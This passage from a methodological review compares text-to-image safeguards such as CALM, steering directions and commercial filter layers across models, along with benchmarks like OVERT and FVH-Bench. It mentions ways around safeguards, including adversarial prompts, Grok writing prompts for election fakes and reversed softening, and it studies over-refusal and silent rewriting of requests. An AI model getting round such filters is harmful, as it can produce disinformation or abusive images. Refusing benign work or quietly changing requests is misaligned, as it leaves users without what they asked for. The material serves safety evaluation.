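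CALM, the paper's own safeguard, stores harmful phrases paired with harmless counterparts instead of one region. If a prompt's embedding has a similarity of 0.30 to a harmful phrase and 0.22 to its counterpart, the margin is +0.08, which counts as evidence for that category. CALM selects at most three categories per prompt and moves only the offending tokens, just far enough to reach the harmless side. It also corrects the guidance during the first 30% of denoising steps.

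A vision-language model judged each picture generated from 379 I2P prompts separately for each of the seven categories. The average unsafe rate fell from 37.8% to 15.9% with CALM, the lowest rate among the safeguards tested.

For newer models, the researchers encoded the same phrase pairs with each model's own text encoder. The table shows the share of Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts for which NudeNet detected nudity. The last column gives the CLIP similarity, without and with CALM, between the pictures and harmless versions of the prompts.

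| Model | No safeguard | Safe Latent Diffusion | SAFREE | CALM | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7% | 64.6% | 27.8% | 7.6% | 0.273 → 0.276 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 69.6% | 70.9% | 30.4% | 24.1% | 0.282 → 0.275 |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4% | 64.6% | 72.2% | 43.0% | 0.311 → 0.286 |
| SANA 1.5 | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.8% | 16.5% | 0.324 → 0.296 |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0% | 55.7% | 32.9% | 19.0% | 0.268 → 0.264 |

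CALM had the lowest rate of detected nudity on every model, but its advantage shrank. It removed 90% of the detected nudity on version 1.4, 65% on XL and 41% on FLUX.1. It did not reduce similarity on version 1.4, but reduced it by about 8% on FLUX.1 and 9% on SANA. On OmniGen2, SAFREE reduced similarity far more, from 0.268 to 0.194.

The nudity rates in the table all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 79, so the samples are small. SAFREE lowers FLUX.1's count by only one prompt, from 58 to 57. This agrees with Xue and colleagues, who adapted SAFREE separately and found that it doesn't help FLUX.1. CALM's lead over SAFREE on XL is only five prompts, too few to show which is better. The trial on newer models covered only nudity, so it doesn't show whether CALM's broader protection on version 1.4 extends to them.

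### Moving a safety direction between models

Poppi and colleagues tried to transfer the safeguard itself, starting from a language model that can't draw at all. They took 1,000 pairs of prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe version of the same scene, and averaged the difference between the language model's internal vectors:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i^{\text{safe}}) - h(x_i^{\text{unsafe}})\big)$$

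The result is a direction pointing from unsafe towards safe. The researchers then ran 27,000 harmless texts through both the language model and the image model's text encoder, and fitted a formula that converts the language model's vectors into vectors for the text encoder. They used this formula to convert the safety direction, so they needed no harmful examples for the image model. They then added the converted direction to every token of each new prompt.

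The table shows results with Llama 3.1 as the language model. Each cell gives the share of I2P pictures that Q16 or NudeNet flagged, then the FID on harmless captions. Ridge regression and rotation are two ways of fitting the conversion.

| | No change | Random direction | Moved with ridge regression | Moved with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 30.7% / 29.2 | 28.1% / 31.8 | 11.0% / 35.5 | 3.8% / 34.4 |
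| FLUX.1 Dev | 28.6% / 34.5 | 29.9% / 36.6 | 12.4% / 42.4 | 3.5% / 49.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% / 31.5 | 22.2% / 42.1 | 17.1% / 33.9 | 8.7% / 43.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% / 31.7 | 17.1% / 45.8 | 10.5% / 42.2 | 0.2% / 73.5 |

The random direction serves as a control. It did almost nothing on FLUX.1, so the large drop in flagged pictures there comes from the safety direction. But on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, the random direction removed over 40% of the flagged pictures, probably by degrading the images. On Qwen-Image, the safety direction from ridge regression still did better than the random one, with fewer flagged pictures and a better FID.

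The 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo is much less impressive because FID more than doubled and the similarity between captions and pictures fell from 0.319 to 0.249. Q16 and NudeNet normally flag some harmless pictures, so a rate near zero suggests that many pictures no longer showed anything recognisable.

With ridge regression, the moved direction worked almost as well as one learned from harmful prompts on the image model itself, which gave rates of 8.5% to 16.3%. This is good evidence that text encoders and language models represent harmful content in related ways. It is weaker evidence about the networks that draw the pictures, because the method changes only the encoder's output.

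A single direction can evidently remove a lot without covering every harmful category well. Poppi and colleagues got a better balance of safety and fidelity on FLUX.1 Schnell with separate directions for each category, provided the prompt's category was known. The success of a single direction therefore may not conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that harmful categories have little in common.

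### Generators that understand more

Better understanding can make a model less safe. Leng and colleagues compared two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, with five generators built on multimodal language models: Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. They used 1,184 prompts: 404 from Lexica, 500 from the message board 4chan, 220 from I2P and 60 from templates. Each model made ten pictures per prompt with external safeguards off, for a total of 82,880.

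The multimodal generators generally produced more unsafe pictures than the Stable Diffusion models. On the longer template prompts, 30.0% of TokenFlow's pictures and 61.3% of Janus Pro's were unsafe, compared with 28.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20.0% for Turbo.

Many of the diffusion models' "safe" pictures were broken. The researchers took 50 of the 4chan prompts and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced broken pictures, either garbled or showing the prompt's own words, for 80.0% of the harmful versions and 75.5% of the harmless ones. No multimodal generator did so more than 5.5% of the time. The judge rated 99.4% of the broken pictures from harmful prompts as safe.

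Damage on this scale can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model spoils 80 of 100 pictures and the judge flags 5 of the remaining 20 as unsafe, while another spoils none of its 100 and the judge flags 15. The first model has the lower unsafe rate across all pictures, 5% against 15%, but the higher rate among intact pictures, 25% against 15%.

How often a model produces harmful images depends heavily on how people write the prompts. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found violence in 98% of the images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated from gore prompts, so the model can follow a harmful request when it reads like a description of a picture, but 4chan posts often don't read that way.

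The prompt's language makes a similar difference. When Leng and colleagues translated the longer template prompts into Chinese, the two diffusion models produced no unsafe images because they didn't understand the requests, while 24.3% of VILA-U's images and 19.7% of Janus Pro's were unsafe. The researchers also considered whether multimodal models make prompts more harmful when interpreting them, but the three models that could rewrite prompts made them less toxic.

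The main results use OpenAI's moderation tool, which agreed with people most often (89.2%) in the 400-picture check described earlier. MultiHeaded, which agreed 73.5% of the time, served as a second check. The safety checker agreed least often, at 59.0%.

The second check, using OpenAI's tool, gives less clear-cut results than the paper suggests. Bagel, Janus Pro and VILA-U still had higher shares of unsafe images than both diffusion models on every prompt set. But Janus had a lower share than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on both sets of template prompts, as did TokenFlow on I2P and the shorter templates. OpenAI's tool may also miss more unsafe images from one kind of generator than from another. Its recall differed widely between generators in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' data, and a high overall agreement rate can't rule out a similar difference here.

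Several multimodal generators appear to produce more unsafe pictures than Stable Diffusion 3.5, partly because they can draw what the prompt means. An output filter didn't remove the difference. On the longer templates, the filter lowered the share of unsafe pictures from 61.3% to 44.3% for Janus Pro and from 28.0% to 19.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but left TokenFlow's at 30.0%.

### Offensive text, a harm that version 1.4 hides

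Because version 1.4 usually draws gibberish instead of words, as in the earlier placard example, it can't test a filter for offensive writing.

*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* introduces ToxicBench, a set of prompts that test whether a model will write offensive words in its images. It combines 218 templates, such as a panda holding a sign, with 437 offensive words, and pairs each word with a harmless one. Software reads the lettering in each image and counts how many characters would have to change to produce the requested word. For offensive words, the average was 3.6 characters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 for XL and 1.8 for Stable Diffusion 3. The paper attributes much of this gain in spelling accuracy to newer text encoders.

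DeepFloyd IF is another open diffusion model. The filters' weaknesses show when the words in a picture are legible. The table gives the share of pictures with offensive words that two detectors caught. The second detector reads the text in a picture and passes it to a classifier of toxic language.

| | Safety checker | Text reader and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 46% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 33% | 76% |
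| DeepFloyd IF | 34% | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 27% | 50% |

The text reader did worst on XL. A small spelling mistake can make it miss a word that people still recognise. The safety checker caught some of the words although nobody designed it for text, probably because CLIP associates written words with the things they name. A tester should run the checker on the same signs with harmless words to find out how many of its flags the offensive word caused.

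The paper's own remedy is to retrain the few layers that draw lettering. In a user study, this reduced the share of offensive words that people recognised from 78.7% to 26.6%. It also reduced the share of harmless words they could read from 83.4% to 55.4%, which makes the model much less useful for legitimate lettering such as shop signs.

### The three-model check

A tester with a result from version 1.4 can check it on three more models:

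1. **The same text encoder.** Version 1.5 is the obvious choice, subject to the concerns about its training data. If the result fails here, it probably depends on details of version 1.4's weights.
2. **A different encoder.** XL is easy to obtain, but one of its two encoders is the same CLIP model that version 1.4 uses. Version 2.1 replaces the encoder completely, though its training data changed as well and only users' copies remain.
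3. **A different design.** FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large will do for a diffusion transformer. A claim about image generators in general also needs a multimodal generator such as Janus Pro.

On each model, the tester first runs the prompts with the safeguard off, using that model's normal settings, and counts how many pictures are harmful and how many are damaged. If too few are harmful or too many are damaged, the tester can't use that model to test the safeguard on those prompts. For prompts that ask for offensive text, the tester can first ask for harmless words and check whether the model draws them legibly.

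The tester then repeats the run with the safeguard on, has people label a new sample from each model, and measures how much fidelity drops on harmless prompts. If the safeguard changes embeddings or internal activity, the tester also tries a random change of the same size to see how much of the effect comes from damage alone. The record should state whether the tester reused the safeguard unchanged, re-encoded its phrases, or retrained it.

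| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| It holds only on version 1.4 | The safeguard works on Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| It holds on version 1.5 but not on XL or FLUX.1 | It works on two closely related models and may depend on their encoder |
| It holds on all three, but only after retraining | The training method works on these models, but a finished safeguard doesn't carry over |
| It holds on all three unchanged | The safeguard works on these models for the harms tested |
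| The unprotected model produces almost nothing harmful | None for that model |

An appropriately limited claim about CALM would be that it reduced detected nudity for 79 adversarial prompts by 90% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 65% on Stable Diffusion XL and 41% on FLUX.1, after its developers re-encoded its phrases for each model. The claim would also include that images from FLUX.1 matched the harmless prompts about 8% less well.

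## Comparing the test bed with closed commercial systems

A tester can't switch off the safeguards on a commercial image generator, so paired runs with and without them are impossible. The tester can still send the same prompts to an open model and a commercial service and compare the outcomes, but it is hard to tell what each outcome means and how much of the open model's result should carry over to the commercial service.

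### The layers around a commercial generator

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated 8 September 2026, describes several checks on each request. A language model reads the request before the image model receives anything, and refuses it if it violates OpenAI's policy. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks the text and any uploaded pictures and can stop the generation. The same model inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. It considers what the request is for as well as what the picture shows.

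OpenAI also filters its training data. After delivery, automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of biological misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved. Each picture carries C2PA metadata, a standard record of its origin, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks help people identify a picture later but don't prevent anyone from making it.

The language model can also change the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a researched and planned picture. The image model may therefore work from text that is very different from what the tester typed.

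Other companies have combined these layers differently. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Imagen 3 as filtering both the prompt and the picture. FLUX1.1-Pro, from Black Forest Labs, relied on a filter that checked the finished picture, and customers could choose how strict it was.

| Layer | What the user may see | Counterpart in a Stable Diffusion 1.4 test bed |
|---|---|---|
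| Account rules and monitoring | A suspended account | None |
| Language model that reads the request | A refusal in words, an offer of something else, or a picture of a rewritten request | None |
| Filter on the prompt and uploaded pictures | An error or a refusal | None, unless the tester adds one |
| Image model | A picture | The U-Net and the decoder |
| Filter on the finished picture | An error, a refusal or a black picture | Safety checker |

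### Coding what comes back

An outsider testing a closed système sees only the reply and how long it took, and the reply often doesn't show which layer produced it. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* lists further obstacles to auditing: it is costly, many services have no interface for automated tests, and the output is random, so large samples are needed.

Errors, refusal messages and softened images need separate codes because they mean different things. Suppose a service refuses four of 200 harmless requests, and another six fail because the server is busy. A tester who counts every error as a refusal will report an over-refusal rate of 5% instead of 2%.

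A refusal message shows that the system declined the request, but it may come with an offer to make something else. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that declined to make a fake government memo but offered to make one marked as fictional. Accepting the offer starts a different request, so the tester should code the first reply before continuing.

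A softened image shows most of what the user requested but leaves out or changes the harmful part. When Ahmed's team requested a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, the video and image generator Runway replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. A softened image counts towards the safe response rate but not the refusal rate. Softening may protect less than a refusal, since Ahmed reports that another service easily reversed the change.

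As with open models, a missing detail may only mean that the model failed to draw it. Requesting the same object in a harmless scene helps test this explanation. If the service can draw ballots on a table at a polling station, inability is less likely to be why they are missing from the picture it produced for the original request.

Softening also affects harmless requests, but over-refusal rates don't measure this. Cheng and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rewrite benign prompts about illegal activities to make them more acceptable. Refusals on the ChatGPT website fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. A service that rewrote requests this way without telling the user would seem to have almost no over-refusal, even though it changed the meaning of more than half of them.

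### How OVERT built its prompts

OVERT is a set of 4,600 benign prompts that look risky and 1,785 harmful ones. They cover nine categories: individual privacy, information about organisations, copyright, discrimination, self-harm, sexual content, illegal activities, unethical or unsafe actions, and violence.

Cheng and colleagues started from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for language models, and took harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse. GPT-4o sorted them into categories, matching human judgement on 80.5% of a sample of 200. Gemini 2.0 Flash then turned each prompt into a request for a picture and wrote variations. The original prompts on violence and discrimination were too mild or too absurd to provoke refusals, so Gemini wrote new ones from instructions and examples. One of the new prompts asks for a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger.

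Gemini also labelled the resulting prompts as benign or harmful, and the researchers discarded the harmful ones. Because Gemini was labelling its own output, two of the researchers labelled 100 prompts per category themselves. Of the prompts Gemini had labelled benign, 92.6% to 100% were benign, depending on the category. Software then removed near-duplicates.

The last step removed prompts too tame to provoke a refusal. The researchers gave each prompt eight times to Chameleon-7B, an open model that handles text and pictures. In five categories, they kept a prompt if the model refused it at least once, but for illegal activities they kept it only if the model refused all eight times.

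Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this selection favours prompts that Chameleon tends to refuse, and note that the other systems don't share this particular bias. Comparisons between the other systems are therefore reasonably fair, but their refusal rates can't be taken as typical. Every prompt had already provoked at least one refusal, so a rate of 30% on OVERT doesn't mean that a service refuses 30% of harmless requests that merely sound risky. The categories can't be compared safely either, because the prompts about illegal activities were selected much more strictly than those about copyright.

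The selection may also have raised the share of mislabelled prompts. In the self-harm sample, which the researchers took before the selection, five of the 68 prompts that Gemini labelled benign (about 7%) were actually harmful. Chameleon was probably more likely to refuse those five than the other 63, so the share of harmful prompts in the final self-harm set could be higher than 7%. A system is right to refuse those harmful prompts.

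Gemini created the harmful set by rewriting benign prompts with as few changes as possible. Human checkers judged 4.5% of a sample of 200 rewritten prompts to be safe. The set contains straightforward harmful requests but no prompts designed to get past a filter.

OVERT also applies one idea of "benign" to every service. For example, it treats educational use of copyrighted characters as acceptable, but a company may forbid those characters altogether, so refusing them isn't always over-refusal. Cheng and colleagues show that changing the instructions to Gemini can adapt the prompts to another policy, such as one that allows only works by dead authors.

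### What the five systems refused

The researchers tested Imagen 3, FLUX1.1-Pro, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with the external safety checker, and DALL-E 3. They tested DALL-E 3 through both the API (the interface for developers' software) and the ChatGPT website. For each category, they used 200 benign prompts and about as many harmful ones, but only 100 of each on the website, where they had to work by hand.

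What counted as a refusal depended on the system: an error message from Imagen 3 or the DALL-E 3 API, certain words in the website's reply, a black picture from FLUX1.1-Pro, or a flag from Stable Diffusion's safety checker. Three vision-language models voted on whether each delivered picture was harmful.

| | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe response rate on harmful prompts |
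|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise a tradeoff in which systems that respond more safely to harmful prompts also tend to refuse more benign ones. But the DALL-E 3 API refused fewer benign prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro and had a higher safe response rate than either.

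Stable Diffusion's low rates are unsurprising, because the model can't decline a request and the safety checker covers only sexual content. For harmful prompts in that category, the checker blocked 16.5% of the pictures, and the safe response rate was 39.7%. The difference of 23.2 percentage points is the share of prompts that produced a harmless picture the checker didn't block. The remaining 60.3% of prompts produced a harmful picture that the user would have received.

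These figures also imply that the checker's recall was at most 21%. Even if every picture it blocked was harmful, it caught only 16.5 of every 76.8 harmful pictures. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.727 on sexual content in generated pictures, which requires a recall of at least 57%.

The two tests defined sexual content differently, which could explain much of the gap. OVERT's category includes anything meant to arouse, even without nudity. Its judges also considered both the prompt and the image, while the safety checker evaluates only the image.

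### One model with two interfaces

DALL-E 3 refused 18.5% of benign prompts through the API and 51.7% on the website. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the website used the same filters with a stricter policy, to suit the general public.

The difference between the API and the website appears to vary by category. The API refused 7.5% of benign prompts about individuals' privacy, while the website refused 88.0%. For benign sexual prompts, the refusal rates were nearly equal, at 34.0% for the API and 36.5% for the website. The website refused fewer of the harmful self-harm prompts than the API did, 57.0% against 74.2%, and sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

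Uniformly stricter settings would not produce this pattern. Website users reached DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, which may have refused some requests itself. Differences in how refusals were coded could also contribute. The researchers asked DALL-E 3 to use every prompt exactly as written, but it normally rewrote prompts, so ordinary users may have had a different experience from either test.

A claim such as "DALL-E 3 refuses half of benign prompts" is incomplete unless it names the interface used to access the model. A tester comparing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 could reach quite different conclusions depending on that interface.

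### When benign prompts fare worse

Two systems refused benign prompts about illegal activities more often than harmful ones. FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% of the benign prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones, and the DALL-E 3 website refused 74.0% and 67.0%. In one pair, the benign prompt, which set a drug-smuggling plan in a video game, led to a refusal, but the harmful one, which presented the plan as real, did not.

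Cheng and colleagues conclude that the two systems' refusal mechanisms may have critical flaws. The website's seven-point difference could easily be due to chance, with only 100 prompts on each side. FLUX1.1-Pro's 14-point difference, with about 200 prompts on each side, is harder to attribute to chance.

Another possible cause is how the researchers selected the prompts. Chameleon had refused every benign prompt in this category eight times out of eight, so these prompts were unusually likely to provoke refusals. The harmful versions didn't go through that selection, and Gemini had instructions to avoid words such as "illegal" when writing them. A filter that reacts to alarming words or images could then refuse the benign version more often. That would still be a fault in the filter, but it might appear much less often with a different selection of prompts.

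Imagen 3 and the DALL-E 3 API refused more of the harmful prompts in the same category, so the selection can't be the whole explanation. A direct test would run the harmful prompts through Chameleon too, and compare only pairs in which Chameleon refused both versions the same number of times.

### FVH-Bench and current systems

All the systems OVERT tested are now dated. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* introduced image generation built into the GPT-4o language model and described it as a more capable approach than the DALL-E series.

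For systems in use in 2026, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, tested 11 generators on what they call functional visual harm. This is harm that comes from what a picture lets someone do, even if it shows nothing shocking. The 669 prompts cover five functions:

- guiding a dangerous action
- fabricating evidence
- imitating a digital interface
- imitating an authority
- packaging harmful content to persuade people

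AI agents built on GPT-5.4 planned, wrote and reviewed the prompts. Five people then assessed each prompt, and at least four had to approve it.

Zhu and colleagues counted technical failures separately from refusals. Three AI judges scored each delivered picture from 1 to 5 for how fully it fulfilled the harmful request and how useful it would be for the intended harm. On 300 pictures, the judges' scores closely matched the ranking of human ratings, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.94. The table shows one system from each company.

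| | Refused | Harm realised (1–5) | Usability for harm (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 5.38% | 4.93 | 4.20 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 2.54% | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite (ByteDance) | 2.54% | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 (xAI) | 1.05% | 4.76 | 4.18 |
| Wan 2.7 Image (Alibaba) | 0.45% | 3.68 | 3.46 |

The average refusal rate across all 11 systems was 2.45%, close to Stable Diffusion's 3.0% on OVERT's harmful prompts, but the two benchmarks test different kinds of request. OVERT's harmful prompts often describe something visibly wrong, such as a bloody crime scene, while an FVH-Bench picture may look like an ordinary form or diagram. The similar rates therefore don't show that commercial systems have become as permissive as Stable Diffusion. FVH-Bench shows that current safeguards have a large gap for the kind of request it tests, but it provides little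 evidence about how they handle nudity or gore.

GPT Image 2 refused the most prompts but also had the highest harm scores, because its pictures followed the requests most closely. Wan 2.7 Image refused almost no prompts and had the lowest harm scores. Ranking the systems by refusals alone would therefore make GPT Image 2 look the safest, despite its harm scores.

OpenAI's own results look very different from those of Zhu and colleagues. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0, which presumably used GPT Image 2, on prompts written to violate its policies. Of the outcomes, 75.2% were safe images, 23.1% were blocked requests and 1.64% were unsafe images shown to the user. For the main Images 2.5 model, the figures were 77.0%, 21.9% and 1.09%. Both sets of results could be right, because the two groups used different prompts and definitions of harm.

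OpenAI's results vary widely between categories, which the averages don't show. Safeguards on the main Images 2.5 model blocked 89.1% of sexual requests but only 9.2% of political ones. For 90.4% of political requests, the model produced an image that the automatic judge rated safe. The published results don't separate softened images from ones in which the model failed to draw the harmful part.

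Some of the samples were probably small. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, in which case the reported unsafe rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in unsafe images between versions 2.0 and 2.5. It also reported no results for harmless requests, so the over-refusal rate can't be calculated.

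### Closed systems change between tests

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested AI services on false claims about US elections. It repeated the image tests in October. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, explains the method in Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). The team asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence supporting familiar false claims, such as the claim that voting machines are rigged. Most of the chatbots declined, but xAI's Grok wrote the prompts, and the team used them on a range of tools.

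In the spring, all six image generators produced fake election material. By October, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), one had improved, two had made it easier to create convincing fakes, and the others had changed little.

| | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Some realistic fakes | Cartoon illustrations |
| Gemini | A visible watermark | More realistic pictures and no visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
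| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

The Center's own article, Ahmed and Doyle's *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (2026), has a stronger title, which fits at most two of the six generators.

The behavior of ChatGPT's two modes also changed. In the first round, in spring, the slower mode would produce the fake memo only with a label marking it as fictional, while the faster mode removed the label when asked. In October, the faster mode returned a cartoon and the slower one refused outright. A tester who compared the spring result from one mode with the October result from the other would have mistaken a difference between modes for a change over time.

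Individual examples like the executive order are weak evidence of change, because the output is partly random. If Meta AI refused that prompt half the time in both months, a single attempt in each would give a refusal followed by a picture a quarter of the time. Several attempts per prompt in each round would give a better test of whether the refusal rate had changed. The evidence of a change in ChatGPT is more convincing, because Ahmed reports getting cartoons consistently across the election fraud prompts.

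Even this improvement may have been narrow. In late October, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new generator produced images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center had mostly tested claims about voting, and a safeguard could handle one kind of claim better than the other.

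A system's explanation for its behaviour can also change while the behaviour stays the same. In one run, Grok's reply included a statement that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities. In a later run, Grok still wrote the prompts but left out that statement. Testers should record such explanations without treating them as proof of how the safeguard works.

OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026 and Images 2.5 in September. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) gives 4 November as the release date of the next version. A study of ChatGPT that ran from August to November would have covered all three. The company also says that it continuously improves its safety classifier, so the same version can behave differently a month later. By contrast, Stable Diffusion 1.4's weight files don't change after a tester downloads them.

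To detect such changes, a tester can run a fixed set of perhaps 50 prompts, including ordinary ones, several times each at the start and end of a study. If the refusal rate on this set changes by more than chance would explain, the tester shouldn't pool results from before and after the change. The tester should also record the date, interface, mode, type of account and any version name the service displays.

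### Four claims about transfer

A finding on Stable Diffusion can support several claims about commercial systems, and some are much easier to defend than others.

If two services use the same image filter with the same weights and thresholds, it should make essentially the same decision about the same picture. The safety checker's results are consistent with this. In OVERT, it flagged 16.5% of the pictures Stable Diffusion 3.5 made from harmful sexual prompts and at most 6.1% in any other category, which is roughly what we would expect from the audit of its concepts on version 1.4.

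The claim applies only to the component, though, not the whole service. DALL-E 3 behaved very differently through its two interfaces, although both nominally used the same image model. A filter's error rates can also change with the generator, because different generators produce different images.

The claim is also hard to apply, because an outsider often doesn't know which components a company uses. If a company relied on an open guard model, tests of that model would be directly relevant. Zhu and colleagues tested five such models on 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful. Given only the picture, the models detected between 1.6% and 44.0% of them. A service that used one of these models as its only output filter would probably miss most pictures of this kind.

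There is good evidence that a failure found on an open model is worth looking for in other systems. FLUX1.1-Pro's image filter had a gap similar to the one in Stable Diffusion's safety checker. It refused 99.5% of harmful sexual prompts, but only 10.0% of prompts about individuals' privacy and 11.5% of prompts about copyright. Every commercial system that Cheng and colleagues tested also refused some harmless content that resembled something forbidden, as with the swimsuit pictures.

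*GenBreak*, a paper on testing image generators, reports that some prompts researchers found by testing open models also produced harmful pictures on commercial services. This shows that open and commercial systems can share a weakness, but not that they often do, since researchers choose prompts that succeed.

Commercial systems also have failures that a Stable Diffusion test wouldn't reveal. Version 1.4 can't produce the legible documents and interfaces in FVH-Bench, and it has no language model that might refuse a request in one mode and accept it in another.

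In OVERT, the categories that Stable Diffusion's checker refuses most also tend to be the ones that commercial systems refuse most, though this is only a rough check. The table gives the rank correlation between Stable Diffusion's refusal rates and each commercial system's across the nine harmful categories, calculated from Cheng and colleagues' figures. A value of 1 would mean that the two systems rank the categories in the same order, and 0 that their rankings are unrelated.

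| | Rank correlation with Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 0.75 |
| DALL-E 3, API | 0.58 |
| Imagen 3 | 0.41 |
| DALL-E 3, website | 0.02 |

With nine categories, only the correlation for FLUX1.1-Pro is clearly stronger than chance. Of the commercial systems, FLUX1.1-Pro also has the safeguard most like Stable Diffusion's, a filter on the finished picture. The website, where a chatbot handled the request first, shows no relationship. This suggests that category rankings are similar across systems with the same kind of safeguard, although Stable Diffusion refused so little outside sexual content that one or two pictures can change its ranking.

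Rankings of safeguards are harder to check on a commercial system, because an outsider can't install ESD or Safe Latent Diffusion in ChatGPT. These rankings sometimes change even between tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a claim that they would hold on a commercial system needs evidence from the company that runs the system.

Nothing in these tests supports the claim that refusal rates measured on Stable Diffusion hold for commercial systems. Stable Diffusion refused 3.0% of OVERT's harmful prompts, while the commercial systems refused between 48.6% and 76.3%. The systems differ in policy as well as technology. When the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six generators for pictures of well-known people at a protest, Columbia Journalism Review found a "patchwork of restrictions".

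Tests on Stable Diffusion may not predict how often layered commercial systems let harmful requests through, because those systems differ too much from Stable Diffusion and from one another. Suppose a service has three layers, and each catches 60% of harmful requests in tests on open copies. If their misses are unrelated, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, get through. If all three miss the same requests, 40% get through. Outsiders rarely have accurate results for each layer, and even with them, the service's overall rate would be uncertain by a factor of about six.

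The objection holds for rates, but it doesn't refute the narrower claims about components and kinds of failure. If a filter on an open model misclassifies swimsuits as nudity, a tester has a good reason to try swimsuit prompts on a commercial service. The tester then has to measure how often the service refuses them, and measure again when the service changes.
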